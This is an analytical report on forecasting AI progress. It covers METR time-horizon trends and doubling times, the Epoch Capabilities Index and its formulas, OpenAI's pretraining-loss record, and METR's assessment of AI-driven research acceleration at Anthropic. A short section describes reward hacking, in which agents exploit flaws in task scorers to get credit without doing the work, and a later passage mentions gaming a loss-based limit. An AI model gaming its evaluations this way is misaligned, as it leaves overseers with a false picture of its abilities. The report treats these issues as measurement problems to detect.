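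| November 2026 | New suite with longer tasks | GPT-6 Astra, about a working week | About 3.6 months |

The doubling times of seven months and 3.6 months cover different periods and different tasks, so the fall from one to the other isn't necessarily a steady acceleration. November's 3.6 months is also slower than the 2.9 months that version 1.1 gave for the period since 2024. The figures support a faster trend in recent years than the seven-month average since 2019, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the trend was still speeding up during 2026.

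### Turning the trend into a date

Adding the waiting time for the doublings to a starting date gives the forecast:

date = start + doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in early April 2026 and the target is a working month. That is 10.4 times as long, or about 3.4 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches the target in just over 12 months, in April 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it takes nearly 24 months and reaches the target in March 2028.

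A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times the starting horizon, so reaching it takes about seven doublings. AI would get there in May 2028 at the faster rate and in April 2030 at the slower one.

The calculation can also start from the newest horizon, using the date of METR's report, 20 November, and a 40-hour working week.

| Starting point | Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
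|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, early April 2026 | Working month, 167 hours | April 2027 | March 2028 |
| 16 hours, early April 2026 | Working year, 2,000 hours | May 2028 | April 2030 |
| 40 hours, 20 November 2026 | Working month, 167 hours | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| 40 hours, 20 November 2026 | Working year, 2,000 hours | July 2028 | March 2030 |

The later starting point moves the fast dates two or three months later and the slow dates one or two months earlier. The horizon's rise from 16 hours to 40 in seven and a half months is slower than one doubling every 3.6 months, but this is poor evidence of a slowdown. The two horizons come from different task suites, the first was a lower bound, and GPT-6 Astra was already public when METR reported on it. Counting from its release would make the last four dates earlier by the time between its release and METR's report.

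The choice of target affects the forecast date as much as the doubling time does. From the April starting point, changing the doubling time from 3.6 months to seven pushes the date for reaching a working month back by nearly a year. Keeping the doubling time at 3.6 months but changing the target from a working month to a working year delays the date by 13 months. Requiring 80% reliability also raises the target. If 80% horizons are still five times shorter, reaching the target takes another 2.3 doublings, which adds about eight months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower one.

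Forecasters have to judge what length of task AI must be able to complete to reach a milestone, because the trend line doesn't show this and none of the milestones they use is defined in hours. The ability to complete month-long tasks might be enough to automate most coding at an AI company, or even year-long tasks might not be enough. The AI Futures Project has to assume an answer in its own model.

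Uncertainty about the starting horizon has a smaller effect on the forecast date. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the 95% interval for Mythos Preview's horizon gives dates from September 2026 to July 2027 for reaching a working month. The September date, which assumes a starting horizon of 55 hours, has already passed, and the newest reported horizon is about a week, so that starting horizon and doubling time now look wrong together.

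Each date is also for the release of a public model, so the company that makes it could reach the target months earlier.

### How good are the human times?

Measured human times are scarcest for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. In version 1.1, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of tasks across the whole suite had no valid human time, usually because too few people had succeeded. Those tasks were given an expert's figure instead. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates too.

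Excluding very short tasks, only 286 of the 558 human attempts in the 2025 paper succeeded, and METR averages only the successes. Someone who gave up after six hours might have needed ten, so leaving out the failures probably makes tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

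The doubling time is more reliable because an error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change it. If every estimate of how long humans take is half what it should be, every horizon is halved too, and on a logarithmic scale the trend line moves down without changing its slope. At 3.6 months per doubling, even a 2.3-fold error shifts the forecast date by only about four months.

An error that differs between short and long tasks changes the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them sooner, but the available data can't test this. If so, the long tasks are longer than their labels indicate, and horizons have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

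Random errors also flatten the fitted curve, which makes the 50% horizon too long and the 80% horizon too short for a model near the top of the suite. METR (2026) estimated in a March note that correcting for this might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%. Their 80% horizons might rise by about 20%. At the faster doubling time, a 30% cut would delay a forecast date by about two months, and a 60% cut by nearly five.

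### Running out of hard tasks

A model's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success falls to 50%, and estimating it with a fitted curve requires failures as well as successes. By early 2026 the best models failed so few of METR's tasks that their estimated horizons depended on a handful of results. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, though Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally.

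The original suite had a similar problem at shorter task lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, points out that the horizons of frontier models moved through the range of one to four hours during 2025, and that only 14 of the tasks were in that range. With so few tasks, a company that happened to train its model on similar problems could raise the model's measured horizon a lot without making it much better at other tasks.

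Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on the chart represent equal progress. They estimated how hard each task is for AI from the results of 26 models, and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

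Their result matters more for extrapolating the trend than for describing its past. The longest tasks in the old suite took people about 30 hours. A working month is more than five times as long, and a working year nearly 70 times. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the pattern continues at those lengths. The horizon could jump if month-long tasks turned out to be barely harder for AI than week-long ones, or stall if they were much harder. METR can test this on the longer tasks in its November suite, but estimated human times weaken the test.

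### When a success is cheating

A program scores the tasks, so an agent can sometimes get full marks without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in that program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches its runs for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. While preparing version 1.1, METR revised or removed some tasks partly because they were easy to cheat on.

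The right score for a cheating run isn't obvious. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. For a model with few failures, the reviewers' decisions about a few long tasks could change the horizon substantially. Better models may find ways to cheat that earlier ones missed. Cheating that reviewers overlook would then raise the newest horizons more than the older ones and make the doubling time look too short.

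### "Against the METR graph"

Nathan Witkin criticizes the chart on broader grounds in *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer. Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of the METR researchers' own peers. Witkin credits the researchers with being open about the first problem but says they were less open about the second, and also worries that even experts accepted the chart too easily because it fitted what many of them already believed.

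Thomas Kwa, one of the 2025 paper's two lead authors, responded to critics in a January 2026 note for METR (2026). Kwa agrees that many people overstate the measurements' precision and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support, but still believes the core results. A reader replying to Witkin on Transformer's website asked critics to write down exactly where they expect the trend to fail. The reader thought METR's later work had probably disproved some commentators' prediction that the trend wouldn't extend beyond software.

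Witkin is right that the sample is small and unusual. METR typically had about four attempts per task, and most of the people it hired had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But ErnestScribbler's analysis shows that this should affect the horizons much more than the doubling time.

How long a task takes people depends more on how well they know the project than on which university they attended. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes an outsider two hours might therefore take an insider 7 to 24 minutes. For this reason, METR compares its time horizons to the work of a new hire or a freelancer. A forecaster who wants AI to match experienced staff on a month of their own work should raise the target task length by a similar factor, which adds 8 to 15 months to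 the forecast if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

The evidence on whether the tasks are too unrealistic is more mixed. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite standard of success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR later found that models score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests score it.

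METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, with very different horizons. In video understanding, however, it found that the time a task takes humans was a poor guide to whether AI could do it. The November suite partly addresses Witkin's objection by adding open-ended tasks, including some that require judgement, where the models still fell short.

The largest reported gap between METR's tasks and real work comes from company data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons based on METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

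For these comparisons, Naam estimated each model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than using horizons METR had measured. An error in the conversion would therefore change the ratio. If the companies based task lengths on how long their own experienced staff would take, the difference between insiders and contractors could also explain a good part of the gap. But OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign them than on those in METR's original suite.

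A constant gap of 33 to 41 times is just over five doublings, so it would delay the date for any given horizon on real work by about a year and a half if horizons double every 3.6 months, or about three years if they double every seven. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If so, horizons on real work take longer to double than those on METR's tasks, and forecasters would need to measure that trend separately. Four months of data from one company is too little to estimate the trend with any confidence.

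## What do combined benchmark scores and training loss show about the trend?

METR's old task suite became too easy for the best models, and the same happens to other benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Two other measures cover longer periods of progress. One is an index that combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and the other is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Both show faster progress in recent years, but the speed-ups come at different times and differ greatly in size.

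### How an index joins benchmarks together

A benchmark is most informative when models score in the middle of its range, because the scores hardly distinguish better models from worse ones when nearly all of them fail or nearly all succeed. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get close to full marks. That is too short a period to establish a trend that forecasters want to extend by two years or more.

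The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this with item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope, α, sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

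Take two invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1, and two invented models.

| | Easy benchmark (difficulty 130) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (capability 140) | 73% | 27% |
| Model B (capability 160) | 95% | 73% |

Suppose that A took only the easy benchmark and B took only the hard one. Both scored 73%, which looks like a tie. Turning the formula round gives a model's capability from its score, p:

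C = D + ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ α

At 73%, the odds of success are about 2.7 to one, and the natural logarithm of the odds is about 1. Dividing that by 0.1 gives 10, so each model is 10 points above the difficulty of its benchmark, with A at 140 and B at 160. The difficulties come from models tested on both benchmarks. If a model scored 73% on one and 27% on the other, the benchmarks' difficulties would be 20 points apart.

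The example also shows saturation. A later model with a capability of 180 would score 99% on the easy benchmark, only four percentage points more than B. On the hard one it would score 95%, 22 points more than B.

Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at the same time, with a Bayesian model that gives a range of plausible values for each. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, and neither did *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, so the method doesn't assume that capability rises over time. An AI model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, so Epoch AI has to keep adding harder benchmarks as the old ones saturate. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven more in July.

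### The current frontier and what a point means

Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 in its newsletter of 11 November 2026, and on 17 November it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was about level. According to Epoch AI, the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The rate among non-reasoning models was six points a year.

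| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Extending the line from Claude Fable 5 at 14 points a year gives about 168 for 9 November, the day Fable 5.2 came out. Fable 5.2 actually scored nearly six points higher, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Some of that gap may come from the switch to the Bayesian model, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates to 4 November. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September, and the November newsletter gave it 169. One or two models above the line are also weak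 evidence that the slope has changed.

An ECI score is an abstract number on its own, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Twenty points is the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and what a further point adds depends on the benchmark. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A year's progress of 14 points multiplies a model's odds of success by about three on WeirdML and about 19 on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points on WeirdML, or two and a half years at the recent rate. On ARC-AGI it takes about 13 points, or less than a year. (Whether equal steps on any such scale are equal steps in ability is a further problem.)

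The index also averages different skills. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September but didn't lead on software engineering, the skill that matters most for the Automated Coder. A high score doesn't show that a model can do a particular job. In November, Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

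None of the main milestones is defined in ECI points. At 14 points a year, the frontier would rise from 174 to about 202 by November 2028, but a forecaster would still need separate evidence about whether a model scoring 202 could replace a team of researchers.

### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for a change of pace on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, Epoch AI's own index of several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index built from WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each, where y is the measure and t is the number of years since the first observation.

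| Curve | Formula | Growth it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two independent lines | One constant rate for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with one break | Constant, with at most one change |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c × ln t) | Speeds up very gradually |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Speeds up steadily |
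| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Speeds up, at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + b × e^(ct) | Grows by a constant percentage above a baseline |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Heads to infinity at time t₀ |

For the time horizon, y is already a logarithm, so a straight line means a constant doubling time, and the curves that bend upwards are superexponential.

A flexible curve can fit old data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early data, compared its predictions with later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. The main score was the typical size of the error over the following six months, a period that Epoch AI chose before running the tests. It also measured the error for the next release alone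 and over periods of three, nine and 12 months.

Companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only record-setting models, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used a value for every day so that a cluster of releases wouldn't count for more. All four versions led to the same broad conclusions. Epoch AI also tested the ranking of the curves by removing observations and checking whether a different curve ranked first, though it describes this as an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test.

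Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. For these three, the two independent lines predicted best. In that fit, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI doesn't attribute all of this to reasoning itself. Over the same few months, developers also made heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and let models use more computation while answering.

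WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. However, the WeirdML record includes only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test could have missed a real change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer and reinforcement learning works well. The result is therefore weak evidence about the pace of progress on work that is harder to check. Progress on such work matters more for Top-Expert-Dominating AI than for the Automated Coder.

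The timing of the change is less certain than its existence. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October. Methods that look for a single breakpoint return one date even if progress sped up gradually. Epoch AI has noted this limitation in its own work.

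The frontier trend can also bend because a different company takes the lead. On *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist split the ECI by developer. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The blogger asks whether Anthropic's recent speed-up is just a delayed gain from reasoning models. If so, each company's progress accelerated once and then returned to a straight line. In that case, a forecaster who expected a third acceleration because of the first two would predict dates that are too early.

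### Why several curves fit the past

For each measure that accelerated, Epoch AI found that several upward-bending curves also predicted well, so it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. A gentle curve is almost straight over a short period, and the 90% interval for a leading model is often about six ECI points wide, which is enough to hide a slight bend.

Here are three invented curves for an index like the ECI. The linear one is 136 + 14t, the quadratic one is 136.5 + 11t + 1.5t², and the hyperbolic one is 19.8 + 1,206 ÷ (10.33 − t).

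| Curve | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years (today) | After 4 years | Wait from today for a score of 190 | Wait from today for a score of 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 136 | 150 | 164 | 192 | 22 months | 48 months |
| Quadratic | 136.5 | 149 | 164.5 | 204.5 | 16 months | 32 months |
| Hyperbolic | 136.5 | 149 | 164.5 | 210 | 15 months | 28 months |

The curves stay within about a point of each other during the two years of data. Two years later, the highest is 18 points above the lowest. Their dates for the index reaching 190 differ by about seven months, and their dates for it reaching 220 differ by 20 months, so the choice of curve matters more for a distant milestone than for a near one.

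The tests on later data only partly show which curve to use. Epoch AI checked predictions up to 12 months ahead. When it published in April 2026, reasoning models had existed for only 19 months, so no one could yet have tested a two-year forecast based on data from those models alone.

In all eight curves, growth stays constant or speeds up. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) instead fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, to METR's data. In February they reported that the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, had already passed. They also proposed a model in which basic ability and reasoning ability improve at separate rates, which put that point in the near future. METR's own sigmoid fits had put it far in the future, so the same type of curve can give opposite forecasts. The horizons reported since then, at least 16 hours in the spring and about a working week in November,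 are hard to reconcile with a curve in hours that was already levelling off in February, but they don't rule out a later slowdown.

### What pretraining loss measures

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of text. In post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, it learns to answer questions, write code and reason through problems. Pretraining loss measures only the result of the first stage.

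Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for each token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct next token)

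Training loss is lower when a model predicts text better. Giving the correct token a probability of 100% adds 0 to the total, 50% adds 0.69 and 10% adds 2.3. Researchers also call the average loss per token "log-perplexity".

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that progress in prediction is key to understanding advances in AI, because other methods mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. He proposed that companies use loss to set shared safety limits, and judged this urgent enough to justify showing competitors where OpenAI stands.

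overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The middle column below converts each one into the typical probability that the model gave the correct token (a geometric mean).

| Loss | Typical probability | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
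| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | A range where OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" |

The gain from 40% to 47% compounds with each token. Across 100 tokens of typical test code, the model with a loss of 0.76 assigns the actual text about three million times the probability that GPT-4 did.

### The fall in 2026

METR fitted the record with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that point and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

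According to METR's analysis, standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. These laws describe how loss falls as developers use more computation, more data and larger models. The best-known version, from 2020, is a power law, as the programming podcast CoRecursive explains. Each doubling of computation therefore cuts the loss by the same percentage. If the cut is 10%, three doublings take a loss of 1.00 to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.73, which are falls of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08. If computation doubles at regular intervals, the loss falls by a little less each time. Some text is also impossible to predict, which sets a minimum loss and slows the fall further.

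If loss follows a power law, it can fall seven times as fast only if effective compute doubles at least seven times as often. Effective compute that had been tripling every year would now have to grow about 2,200-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing has been growing about threefold a year, so spending alone can't explain the change. Better algorithms or data could explain it, and so could a period before 2026 when OpenAI's pretraining fell short of what its resources allowed.

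gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for that last explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, the company fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and then quickly scaled up with computing power it already had. This would produce a steep fall for a while without any lasting change in the pace of research. The author offers it as the default explanation for others to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

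The earlier part of the record fits this account. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, but *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The average of 0.022 a year therefore combines an early drop with a long plateau. Because that average is so small, slight changes in it also greatly change the ratio between the current rate and the earlier one. If the earlier rate had been 0.03 a year, loss would now be falling five times as fast as before, and if it had been 0.015, ten times as fast.

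Part of the plateau could come from how OpenAI measured loss. GPT-4o divided text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the average loss per token can rise even when a model predicts the text as a whole equally well. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord raised the broader possibility that the chart's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

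The test also consists of code, so a company that put more code into its training data could lower this loss without predicting other text any better. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against training computation, which would help show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs.

Anthropic has since published its own curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Differences in tokenizers and test data make it hard to compare values between companies, but a change of slope within one company's curve would still be informative.

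### From loss to a milestone date

At the 2026 rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of OpenAI's "transformative" range, in about five and a half months. At the earlier rate, it would take more than three years. But "transformative capabilities" isn't a defined milestone, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI can say that groundbreaking mathematics began at around 0.76 because it has already happened, but nobody has an equivalent figure for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027.

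Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect gains from post-training. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. (Those scores probably come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Epoch AI's public scores are about 129 and 147.) Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the public index rose by 27 points while loss barely changed, so a forecast based only on loss would have missed most of the progress in that period.

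In 2026 the mismatch reversed. The improvement in training loss sped up sevenfold, but benchmark progress sped up much less. OpenAI's best ECI score rose from 155 in December 2025 to about 174 in November 2026, or roughly 20 points a year. That is about one and a half times the earlier frontier rate, and the index's change of method may account for some of the increase. Better pretraining may take time to show up in benchmark scores, since developers still have to work out how to build on each new base model.

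Loss could become less reliable if companies adopt it as a limit, because they would then have a reason to keep the measured value high. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick but could miss a subtler one.

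Larsen and his co-authors also think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a Superhuman AI Researcher fairly efficiently. In that case, the milestone could arrive without a further fall in loss.

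## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Benchmark scores and training loss can show that progress has sped up but not why, and a forecast depends on the cause. If a company hires more researchers or repairs a faulty training process, the pace rises once and then levels off. If AI does part of the research, each better model can raise the pace again, and extending a straight line through past results gives dates that are too late.

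Suppose a hypothetical index rose by 14 points a year while people did all the research, and a milestone lies 28 points above today's best model. At that pace, the milestone is two years away. If the pace has risen to 1.9 times the old one and stays there, the wait falls to about 12 and a half months. If the pace also keeps rising, doubling over a year, the wait is about nine and a half months.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

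The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but it supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

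Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR is unsure how far the gains carry over to other work. AP (2026) summarised the finding more broadly, as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

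The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores, because few results link the two scales. To detect a speed-up, Anthropic fits two straight lines, as METR did with OpenAI's training loss, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. This ratio can depend heavily on where the second line starts. For Claude Mythos Preview, it ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, according to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

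METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices in the analysis, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would be hardly any speed-up, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores the least certain.

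Adding the most recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. To place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, METR dated each from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos, with progress at the old pace before and after it. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

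Outside testing had not clearly shown this. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged it roughly on trend, though it couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

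When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's later gains. Alternatively, it suggests, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make the pooled trend a poor guide to Anthropic's real progress. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 would also inflate the 1.9 figure. This fits nostalgebraist's observation that Anthropic's public scores began accelerating more than a year after OpenAI's did.

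### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still list the kinds of evidence it had seen. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

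Readers can therefore see why the speed-up might be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, but not why most of METR's team gave estimates near two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI are also missing. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.) *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so readers can't check how close the company is to a limit on further acceleration.

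Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the question. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy on scaling, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

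METR's independence matters more than usual because so much evidence is missing. It kept control of its methods and conclusions, but it acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

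There is little sign that METR set out to find a large effect. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating. In the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

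The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, but it matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra describes a threshold in that policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

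### Where the 1.7 comes from

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. An index rising 1.9 times as fast as before has the old pace, 1, plus an extra 0.9. AI's share of the extra is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, so the pace with AI's contribution alone is:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Lifland and colleagues round this to 1.7. Splitting the speed-up multiplicatively instead of additively gives almost the same figure, 1.67 (1.9 to the power of 0.8). The choice of starting estimate affects the result much more.

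| Estimate of the speed-up | Overall pace | Pace due to AI, at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main AECI analysis | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 95% interval for that analysis | 1.5–2.8 | 1.4–2.4 |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 | 1.1–2.5 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
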